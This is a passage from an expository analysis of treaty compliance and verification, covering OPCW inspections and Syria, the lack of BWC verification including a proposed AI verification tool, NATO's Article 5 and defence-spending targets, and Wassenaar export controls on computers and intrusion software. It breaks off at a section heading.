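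### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared chemical weapons, totalling 72,304 tonnes of agent, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Russia and the United States owned more than nine tenths of it. According to *Information About the Convention*, published by India's national authority (NACWC), each owner had to pay for the destruction and for the inspectors who watched it. Each had ten years to finish, a deadline that could be extended once, to 2012.

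Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States destroyed its last rocket, filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years late. The delay clearly breached the treaty, but local opposition to incinerators and technical problems had caused it, and inspectors could see that the work was continuing. In 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to let countries that would miss the deadline continue under closer reporting. That decision fits Chayes and Chayes's argument for managing breaches instead of punishing them.

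Inspectors deserve less credit than the tonnage of destroyed weapons suggests. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their weapons. Inspections gave each country evidence that the other was destroying its weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, and inspectors can certify only the destruction of weapons that members have declared.

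### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014. But the declaration was false. Bashar al-Assad's government listed 26 locations, and the OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Government forces went on to attack towns with chlorine and sarin.

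At first the OPCW's investigators could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In 2015 a joint team with the United Nations began to identify those responsible, and it blamed Syria for several attacks, including a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council.

No member of the OPCW has a veto. Members seek consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide a matter of substance. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation name perpetrators itself. A new OPCW team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had attacked Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in 2017, and in April 2021 that it had dropped chlorine on Saraqib in 2018. Nine days after the second report, the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights.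 Syria could no longer vote or hold office in the OPCW, according to the FDD (2025), an American think tank.

i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, and Assad's government did not correct its declaration in response. Voting allowed the members to establish who was responsible despite Russia's opposition, but binding sanctions would still have needed the Security Council.

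Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for a decade, but they gained access to the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By March 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Its executive council restored Syria's rights on 9 July and approved plans to destroy part of the find north of Damascus. The decision was by consensus, according to Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026).

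The OPCW still depends on its members to start an investigation. In October 2025 its director general, Fernando Arias, reminded them that his staff "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025). In July of that year, Ukraine had urged an investigation into alleged Russian chemical attacks, according to a newsletter from MP-IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute.

### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

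Until the late 1960s, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, because armies valued them less and might give them up sooner. The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. Its military considered them slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons for deterrence.

The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors on its territory. Western governments did not insist, because they doubted that inspectors could find a germ weapons programme hidden in ordinary laboratories and thought that a country that cheated would gain little. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Like the chemical convention, it defines the ban by purpose, so parties may not keep microbes or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A party that suspects another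 can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto.

Soon after signing the BWC, the Soviet Union began to greatly expand its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were also cheating, and the treaty gave them no means of checking.

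In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. The United States raised the matter under the convention but could not compel an answer. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. An American-led team later showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

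### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of Iraq's germ weapons increased support for inspections. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures and concluded that some would help (CBW Events, 2025). Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most secure laboratories, vaccine plants and biological defence programmes. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and a party could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

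The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a site off the list or clean it before inspectors came. The negotiator also argued that the visits would expose American drug companies' secrets and weak points in defences against germ attacks. The United States also feared that the protocol would undermine the Australia Group, in which exporting states coordinate controls on chemical and biological goods.

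Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the draft was never meant to provide certainty. A cheat would have to maintain a cover story for years and risk a surprise investigation. Managed access already protected trade secrets in chemical plants, and trial visits in several countries had suggested that it could work at biological sites too.

The American objection was strongest against the random visits, because vaccine plants normally contain fermenters and dangerous bacteria, and finding them would not show that a plant was making weapons. The objection was weaker against investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which start from evidence that something has gone wrong. Such an investigation might have exposed the truth about Sverdlovsk years earlier. Other governments also had reservations, and China, Iran and others wanted looser export controls in return for inspections, so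 the talks might have failed even without the American rejection.

### The working group and the AI proposal

Parties have since relied mainly on voluntary transparency. Each is supposed to report its relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks every year, but nobody checks the reports. In 2025, a record 117 of the 189 members had submitted one by December, according to CBW Events (2025).

In 2022 the BWC's parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus and missed its target of finishing in 2025. In August 2026 the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification, and disputes over export restrictions continued, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

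By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. Even full agreement would not create inspectors, because the draft report proposes a further working group to develop verification measures.

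In September 2025, Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a meaningful opportunity, since the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. But the administration published no plan. In October, the United States (2025) told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted a "suite" of modern tools, a looser aim than a single system.

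American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. They suggested that AI might help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who followed the initiative. The main speaker said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not explain how, and his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. Nothing in CBW Events' daily reports from the August 2026 session suggests that the United States had put forward a system by then.

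These tools could be useful, especially for comparing declarations with trade records and scientific papers, but they would not settle who may enter a laboratory or whether a state must respond when software flags it. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) also asks why governments would trust a shared system whose reasoning they could not examine, and whether a system trained on classified information might leak it.

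### How much inspectors explain

The chemical convention has a better record partly because chemical arsenals are harder to hide. A military chemical arsenal takes tonnes of agent, and making it uses up large amounts of recognisable ingredients. A biological weapons programme can start with a tiny sample. With enough nutrients, a milligram of bacteria that doubled every half hour would weigh about a kilogram after ten hours, because twenty doublings increase it roughly a million times. The IAEA can look for a missing 8 kg of plutonium, but an inventory of a laboratory freezer would not reveal that someone had regrown a sample elsewhere. A state can also do without a stockpile and keep only the ability to make one quickly. Vaccine research uses many of the same organisms and machines as a weapons programme.

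Inspectors have nevertheless found evidence of biological weapons programmes. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts had hidden equipment and rehearsed their answers, but the visitors saw rooms for testing aerosols and explosives and left convinced, though without conclusive proof, that the programme was offensive. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any treaty provides. Even so, Iraq did not admit to having made germ weapons until 1995, after inspectors had obtained records showing that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria were no quicker to find the hidden sites there.

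Technology therefore explains most of the difficulty of routine biological inspections, but it is a poor reason for having no investigators at all. The Soviet programme was large enough to be noticed. Investigators trace an attack or an unusual outbreak through patients, samples and witnesses, whether the cause is a chemical or a germ. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged biological attacks, but cannot force a government to admit them.

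The difference in institutions became clear in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied the charge. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, as the BWC allows, where its proposal for an investigation received two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Most governments considered the charge baseless, but the BWC had no expert body that could examine the laboratories and publish a finding.

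## NATO: a binding alliance with a voluntary spending pledge

Twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on 4 April 1949, and the 32 that now belong to it form the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). They promise to help one another against an attack. This promise is legally binding, but it applies only if someone attacks. The treaty has no inspectors either, but unlike the weapons conventions, it contains no ban for them to check. Members have also pledged to spend a set share of their gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. That pledge is not legally binding, but NATO publishes figures on it every year.

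### What the allies owe one another

Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* treats an armed attack on one party in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each party must then help the victim at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each government chooses how to help, so one might send an armoured division and another ammunition or a field hospital. US senators insisted on this freedom because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. An ally could hardly decide in good faith that no action was necessary while an invader overran its neighbour, but the treaty gives no court the power to overrule that decision.

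Article 6 limits Article 5 to attacks on the parties' territory in Europe and North America, on Turkey, on the parties' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and on their forces in and around those places. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 therefore did not trigger Article 5, because the islands are in the South Atlantic.

Article 3 requires the parties to maintain and develop their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". It is as binding as Article 5, but it gives no figure for troops or money. Iceland, a founding member, has no armed forces.

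The treaty requires unanimity only for inviting new members, but in practice NATO takes all its decisions by consensus. CEPA, an American think tank, reads Article 5 as requiring all allies to vote on whether an armed attack has occurred. However, the text obliges each ally to help and lets it act individually, so a deadlock in NATO's council would hamper the joint command but would not stop willing allies from helping.

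The allies have invoked Article 5 once. The council did so provisionally on 12 September 2001, a day after the attacks on New York and Washington, and confirmed the decision on 4 October, after the United States had presented evidence that the attacks came from abroad. NATO sent surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies and sent ships to the eastern Mediterranean. Allies also shared intelligence and opened their airspace. The United States ran the opening campaign in Afghanistan itself, with partners it chose.

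Because nobody can force an ally to fight, the allies try to make their promise to defend each other believable in advance. They draw up joint defence plans and station troops in each other's countries. British soldiers are stationed in Estonia, so a Russian attack there would involve them from the first day. A British government would then find it much harder to limit its help to a field hospital.

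### Leaving, and the missing power to expel

Under Article 13, a party may leave one year after notifying the US government. Unlike a party leaving the test ban, it does not have to claim that "extraordinary events" have occurred. No state has left the treaty. France withdrew from NATO's joint command in 1966 and rejoined it in 2009, but remained a party to the treaty throughout.

A 2023 US law bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. US courts have never settled whether Congress can stop a president from using a treaty's exit clause, so an expert quoted in Ara's *The Pentagon raises in an internal email suspending Spain from NATO* may be too confident in concluding that the law prevents Donald Trump from leaving. A president could also weaken the alliance without leaving it, by bringing troops home or casting doubt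 on whether he would send any to defend an ally.

The treaty has no procedure for expelling, suspending or penalising a member. In 2026, Spain refused to let the United States use two bases on its territory for operations in the Iran war. An internal Pentagon email listed ways to put pressure on unhelpful allies, including suspending Spain. A NATO official replied that the treaty "does not foresee any provision" for suspension, according to Kyiv Post. The German broadcaster DW said it was unclear how a suspension could work in an organisation that decides by consensus.

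The general rules on material breach would hardly have applied to Spain, because the treaty obliges allies to defend each other but not to join a war that one of them starts.

### From 2 percent to 5 percent

In 2006 NATO's defence ministers agreed on a guideline of 2 percent of GDP for defence spending. Many governments then cut their military budgets after the financial crisis of 2008. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, the allies' leaders repeated the figure in a public declaration, which said only that allies below 2 percent would halt the decline in their spending and "aim to move towards" the guideline within a decade. Spain, which went from 0.92 percent in 2014 to 1.43 percent in 2024, could say it had kept this promise. The leaders also set a goal of spending a fifth of defence budgets on major equipment and research. In 2023 the leaders made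 2 percent a minimum.

In June 2025, at a summit in The Hague, they replaced it with a target of 5 percent by 2035. The summit declaration (NATO, 2025) divides this into at least 3.5 percent for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes, including infrastructure, computer networks, civil preparedness and the arms industry. Allies must submit annual plans that show "a credible, incremental path" to the 3.5 percent, and they will review the arrangement in 2029. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, describes the target as a response to Trump's demands. The split let leaders announce the 5 percent he wanted while pledging as little as 3.5 percent for core defence.

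This wording is firmer than the Wales pledge, since allies "will allocate" the money, but it is still a political commitment. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, did not block the declaration but said Spain would not need to spend so much. Spain reached an understanding with NATO that lets it set its own limit of 2.1 percent, according to Hernández (2026), in *Nato confirms that Spain reached 2% of GDP defence spending in 2025*. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, denied that this was an opt-out and predicted that Spain would need 3.5 percent to provide the forces it had promised.

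The next summit, in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, set no new spending target. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, NATO leaders said allies were delivering on the Hague commitment, announced more than $50 billion in new procurement and pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine that year. Spain again opposed the 5 percent target. Trump had threatened to cut off trade with the country, but on the flight home he said Spain had "honoured a request for lots of payment", according to ANI's *Trump Hails Spain’s NATO Spending U-Turn* (2026). The Spanish government denied making any commitment.

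### How NATO checks the promise

NATO has used a common definition of defence spending since 1963, so governments cannot each choose their own. The definition covers payments by a national government for its own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance as a whole (NATO, 2026). Pensions for retired soldiers count, but civil defence does not. Spending on police and coast guards counts only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command. If 2,000 of a country's 10,000 border guards meet these conditions, it may report a fifth of the cost.

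Each defence ministry reports its past spending and its estimate for the current year, and NATO publishes the figures in a table. Journalists and opposition parties can quickly see which governments are behind.

Spending is only a rough measure of military strength, so NATO also sets targets for forces through a defence planning process that runs in four-year cycles. The allies first agree on the operations they should be able to carry out together. Planners then work out what forces those operations would need, such as brigades, air-defence batteries and tanker aircraft, and divide the list among the allies. Each ally discusses its draft targets with NATO's staff before all the allies examine them together. Under an exception to the consensus rule known as "consensus minus one", a country cannot veto its own targets if every other ally agrees on them. The staff later assess each ally's progress,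 and the other allies can question its officials about any gaps.

NATO has no penalty for an ally that misses its targets. It keeps most of the targets secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sánchez or Rutte was right about what Spain's share of the forces would cost.

Other allies have improvised penalties for low spending. Before the Ankara summit, they warned Albania that it could lose the right to host the next summit, according to Metro's *NAVO* (2026). Trump threatened Spain with tariffs because it was the only ally that had not committed to 5 percent, as TRT World's *US mulls tariffs to pressure Spain on NATO defence commitments* reported. As a candidate in February 2024, he had said he would encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to allies that did not pay enough. When an ally misses the voluntary target, the others are still bound by Article 5, but an ally that depends on American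 troops cannot rely on that obligation.

### Who reached 2 percent

The table combines spending data from NATO (2025) for the years to 2024 with later figures, and leaves out Iceland. The right-hand column gives the combined share of GDP for all allies except the United States.

| Year | Allies at 2 percent or more | Europe and Canada combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 | 1.40% |
| 2021 | 6 of 29 | 1.63% |
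| 2024 | 18 of 31 | 1.99% |
| 2025 | 28 of 31 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 30 of 31 | 2.53% |

The three allies that spent at least 2 percent of GDP on defence in 2014 were the United States, Britain and Greece. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from NATO's July 2026 release, as analysed in *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research centre. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece should already exceed 3.5 percent in 2026, with Lithuania highest at 5.33 percent. Slovenia, at 1.61 percent, is the only ally that NATO expects to stay below 2 percent, and its new government plans to spend more.

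These counts can change after they are first reported. CBS News reported earlier estimates, apparently for 2024, in which nine allies fell short, which would mean that 22 had reached 2 percent. NATO's later table shows 18. In March 2026 Rutte announced that every ally had met the guideline in 2025 (Al-Monitor 2026). Once governments had supplied data on what they actually spent, Czechia's figure fell to 1.86 percent, Slovenia's to 1.57 and Albania's to 1.48. Rutte called their combined shortfall of $800 million marginal, according to Topky's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky*. The total is small, but the revision shows that a government can be credited with meeting the guideline on the basis of a budget it does not fully spend.

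Because NATO's guideline is a share of GDP, a country with a growing economy can spend much more on defence and still fall short. Denmark spent 22.8 billion kroner on defence in 2014, or 1.15 percent of GDP. By 2021 its spending had risen 46 percent to 33.2 billion, but its GDP had grown by about 30 percent before adjusting for inflation, so the share was only 1.29 percent. Reaching the 2 percent guideline that year would have taken about 51 billion. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Denmark's main parties agreed to reach 2 percent by 2033, and the country did so in 2023. NATO's estimate for 2025 was 98.9 billion kroner, about three times the 2021 figure and 3.22 percent of GDP.

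NATO's 2025 tables list Denmark as one of ten allies with a national law or political agreement to spend at least 2 percent. Such a law can make a voluntary pledge legally binding at home, but it does not guarantee that the country will meet it. Czechia, also on the list, missed the target in 2025. Its prime minister, Andrej Babiš, blamed the previous government and said that his own government would try to reach 2 percent in 2026 but had never promised to succeed.

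### Why spending rose

The Wales pledge, Russia's attacks on Ukraine and American pressure could each explain the rise, and their timing overlaps. The pledge and the annexation of Crimea both came in 2014, so either could explain why the budget cuts ended soon afterwards. Spending by Europe and Canada fell by 0.9 percent in real terms that year and grew every year after that. But as a share of GDP, it rose by only 0.23 percentage points in the eight years to 2022, and then by about 0.6 points in the next three.

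The pledge was probably not the main cause of the increases, because allies that made the same promise responded differently. Those closest to Russia raised their spending first. Between 2014 and 2021 Lithuania went from 0.88 to 1.95 percent of GDP and Latvia from 0.97 to 2.16, while Belgium went from 0.97 to 1.04. Sweden did not join NATO until 2024 and so took no part in the Wales pledge, yet its spending grew by 56 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2021, about twice the rate for NATO's European members and Canada. Finland was also outside the alliance then and, unlike Sweden, has a long land border with Russia, but it increased its spending by only 6 percent, so the threat from Russia does not explain everything.

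At first, American pressure alone did little to raise allied defense spending. Trump berated the allies throughout his first term, but their combined defense spending rose only from 1.45 percent of GDP in 2017 to 1.51 percent in 2019. It jumped to 1.69 percent in 2020, partly because the pandemic shrank their economies.

The pattern changed in 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain all reported spending about 2 percent, up from 1.5 percent or less in 2024. DW counted ten allies that reported between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. These allies were aiming at the guideline. Governments that set their budgets only by the danger from Russia would hardly have landed so close to the same number. The prospect of losing American protection gave the allies a reason to reach the guideline quickly.

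Russia therefore probably explains most of the rise among the eastern and Nordic allies, while American pressure probably explains much of the late rise elsewhere. The pledge gave both groups a common measure, but there is little sign that it would have had much effect without a threat behind it. The two pressures are hard to separate, because American threats to leave Europe undefended are more frightening when Russia is at war. For example, Denmark's increase in 2025 followed both the invasion of Ukraine and Trump's renewed demand for Greenland. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the review that year may help show how much of the rise depended on him.

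### Meeting a target by counting differently

A government can also raise its percentage without buying anything new. In 2015 Britain began counting war pensions, contributions to United Nations peacekeeping and other items in the defense spending it reported to NATO. A parliamentary committee concluded the next year that NATO's rules allowed the changes, but that Britain would have missed the 2 percent guideline without them. In 2025 Italy's government planned to reach the guideline partly by counting existing spending, including on its coast guard.

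The timing of payments can also distort the figures. Bulgaria's defence spending jumped from 1.45 percent of GDP in 2018 to 3.14 percent in 2019, then fell back to 1.59 percent, because the country paid in advance for American fighter jets that arrived years later. A common definition of defence spending limits this kind of distortion but cannot remove it, which is one reason for NATO to check forces as well as spending.

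The 1.5 percent category leaves much more room for creative accounting. Roads, ports and power grids have some military use, and Italian ministers suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 allies will already meet this part of the pledge in 2026, compared with five expected to reach 3.5 percent. But ICDS notes that NATO's official figures do not track progress towards the 1.5 percent target, so outsiders cannot compare what each government has counted.

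## The Wassenaar Arrangement: export controls by voluntary consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an export control regime, a group of supplier states that coordinate which goods and technologies need an export licence. Its 42 members have made a political commitment to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. They keep their reports to one another confidential, whereas NATO publishes figures that show how far each ally has kept its voluntary spending pledge.

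### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The Wassenaar Arrangement's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), gave members much more power over one another's trade. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, from China. Like Wassenaar, CoCom had no treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country applied to its own government. The government had to refer the more sensitive cases to CoCom, where any member could block the sale.

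The veto didn't work if a company lied about what it was selling. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, shipped large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could move along as many as nine axes at once to cut propellers very precisely, and precise propellers make a submarine quieter. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that the machines were a simpler type.

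An employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal informed CoCom in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case resumed only after the United States applied pressure. In 1987 Japanese police arrested two employees, who later received suspended sentences, and the ministry barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and president of Toshiba resigned. Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm out of the American market for three years.

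CoCom could not punish anyone, so enforcement depended on national courts and on access to the American market. It is hard to say how much harm the sale did. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, partly because an American spy, John Walker, had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them.

### A common list without a veto on exports

CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its members closed it on 31 March 1994 and negotiated a successor, mostly in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. They brought in Russia and several of its former allies, and 33 founding states approved the basic text, called the Initial Elements, in July 1996. Nine more have joined since, most recently India in 2017, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists them all. China is not a member.

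The new members would not have joined a body aimed at them. The Initial Elements, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), state that the Arrangement is not "directed against any state or group of states". They also make each export decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so a member can no longer block another's sale. It can still block changes to the common rules, because all joint decisions require consensus, including what goes on the lists and who may join.

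Members promise to control every item on the lists, but Russia and Ukraine have qualified that promise. A footnote records that they treat the dual-use list as a reference to help them select goods for control. France had the same footnote until 2009. Although the Arrangement is not a treaty, the footnote works much like a reservation to one.

### From proposal to licence

The Arrangement has two control lists. The munitions list has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks, warships and ammunition. The dual-use list covers civilian items with military uses, in nine categories that range from special materials to aerospace engines. A recent change to the entry on industrial lasers shows how a list entry comes to affect a company.

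Any member can propose a change to the control lists. Technical officials from the member states meet in Vienna during the year as the Experts Group to examine the proposals. They consider whether the item is important to military capabilities, whether buyers can easily get it from non-members, and whether it can be described precisely enough for an exporter or customs officer to recognise it. If no member objects, the change goes to the plenary, the annual meeting normally held in December. In December 2025 the plenary updated the controls on lasers, including types that car makers and shipbuilders often use, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

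That decision had no legal effect on any company until governments wrote it into their own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) put the December 2015 changes into US regulations the following September. In the European Union, the Commission amends a common list, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have two months to object. According to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Commission adopted the laser change on 14 September 2026. The change took effect on 20 November, almost a year after the plenary.

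The general threshold for one common group of lasers rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). A German manufacturer can now usually export a 1.5-kilowatt model without a licence, but still needs one for a 2.5-kilowatt model. If the buyer is in Japan or the United States, the company can generally rely on a standing EU authorisation. For most other destinations, it must apply to the German licensing office and state who will use the laser and for what purpose.

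Governments differ in what they require of exporters. Under rules that South Korea introduced in September 2026, exporters must verify the buyer, the final user and the intended use before applying for a licence. If any of these changes after the government grants the licence, the exporter must stop the shipment and consult the authorities (Yulchon, *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items*, 2026).

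The licensing officials then weigh the risk that the buyer will use the goods for weapons or pass them on. They can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. Being in another Wassenaar country does not entitle a buyer to the goods.

### What members tell one another

Within the dual-use list are two shorter lists, one of sensitive and one of very sensitive items. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over the very sensitive items, though each decides what that means. The United States, for example, excluded them from most of its standing exemptions from licensing, according to the Commerce Department's *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*. An item's place on these lists also determines what members have to report about exports to non-members:

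| Item | When a member refuses a licence | When a member approves or makes a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Other dual-use items | Totals, twice a year | No report |
| Sensitive and very sensitive items | Each case, within 60 days at most | Totals, twice a year |
| Major weapons and small arms | No report | Quantity and recipient, every six months |

When one member refuses an export, the others may still approve it. Suppose Italy stops a company from selling a sensitive sonar system to a shipyard in a non-member state and informs the other members. A year later, a Japanese company asks to sell the same shipyard an essentially identical system. Japan may approve the sale, but because Italy's refusal is less than three years old, it must tell all the members within 60 days of approving it, by which time the sonar may already have reached the shipyard. If the system were on the ordinary dual-use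 list, Japan would not have to tell anyone.

At their 2002 plenary, members considered requiring consultation with the state that had refused a sale, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The Initial Elements still contained no such requirement when the secretariat reissued them in 2015. Notification after the fact may embarrass a government that undercuts an ally, but only in private, because members treat the reports as privileged diplomatic communications. Outsiders therefore do not know how often one member has sold what another refused.

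The reports also leave out sales between members and weapons that members build for themselves. The Arrangement's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms, but its reporting rules did not cover the forces that Russia assembled to invade Ukraine, a fellow founding member.

### Computers

Computers become faster every year, so a fixed limit on their performance soon covers machines that any office can buy. Since the December 2005 plenary, members have measured a computer by its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in units called weighted teraflops:

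APP = (0.9 × V) + (0.3 × N)

V is the combined peak speed of the vector processors, a specialised type that applies one instruction to long rows of numbers, and N is the combined peak speed of all other processors. Both are measured in trillions of calculations per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. A typical server of the early 2020s had two ordinary processors that could each do about 2.5 trillion such calculations per second, so its APP was about 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

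The table shows how the limit rose. The last column gives how many of these servers a company could have linked into one machine without exceeding the limit.

| List agreed in December | APP limit | Servers below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2011 | 3 | 2 |
| 2013 | 8 | 5 |
| 2014 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 2018 | 29 | 19 |
| 2022 | 70 | 46 |

The last two figures come from the 2018 and 2022 editions of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List*. Over the 17 years the limit rose about 93-fold, doubling roughly every 2.6 years. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rose almost 4,000-fold in the same period. Members therefore relaxed the rules for ordinary computers while keeping the most powerful ones well above the limit.

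If the members had left the limit at 0.75, licensing officials would have spent their time on routine sales of servers that buyers could also get from non-members. But a higher limit is easier to evade, since a buyer can order small servers separately and link them later. APP also excludes calculations on shorter numbers, which matter most for artificial intelligence, so the newer controls on AI chips use a different measure.

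### Intrusion software

The members found it harder to agree on what to control in surveillance software than in computers. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and researchers found evidence that governments were using European products to break into dissidents' phones and computers. At Britain's suggestion, the December 2013 plenary added a control on tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade or defeat a device's defences and then extract data or make the device run outside instructions.

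The drafters put export controls on the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list because otherwise anyone with an infected laptop might have needed a licence to cross a border.

When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control in May 2015, security researchers objected that much of their own work was the same as that of the spyware companies. To prove that a program has a dangerous flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, and a company that tests its own defences uses tools that break into computers. Under the proposal, an engineer in California might have needed a licence to send details of a flaw to the software's maker in Germany, or even to discuss them with a foreign colleague in the same office. Hackers could have used the flaw while the engineer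 waited for the licence. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

The department received more than 260 comments and withdrew the proposal. The United States then asked the other members to change the control itself. They made only small changes in 2016, but in December 2017 they exempted the exchange of technology for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting flaws to those who can fix them, and for "cyber incident response". They also changed the software control to refer to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it, but they kept the control on tools that generate or deliver intrusion software. The United States put the revised version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

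The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by defining chemical weapons by purpose. A control list, by contrast, has to describe an item by its technical features, so that an exporter can tell before a sale whether it needs a licence. That works for a laser, because the exporter can measure its power. The 2013 entry failed because attackers and defenders use code with the same features, and the 2017 revision solved part of the problem by making the controls depend partly on purpose.

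The control had some effect on the companies it was meant for, but the effect depended on which exports each government was willing to refuse. Italy required the spyware maker Hacking Team to obtain export licences, but first gave it a broad authorisation, which it revoked only in 2016. Israel, which is not a member, based its own control list largely on Wassenaar's but still licensed the NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

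### Russia's objections since 2022

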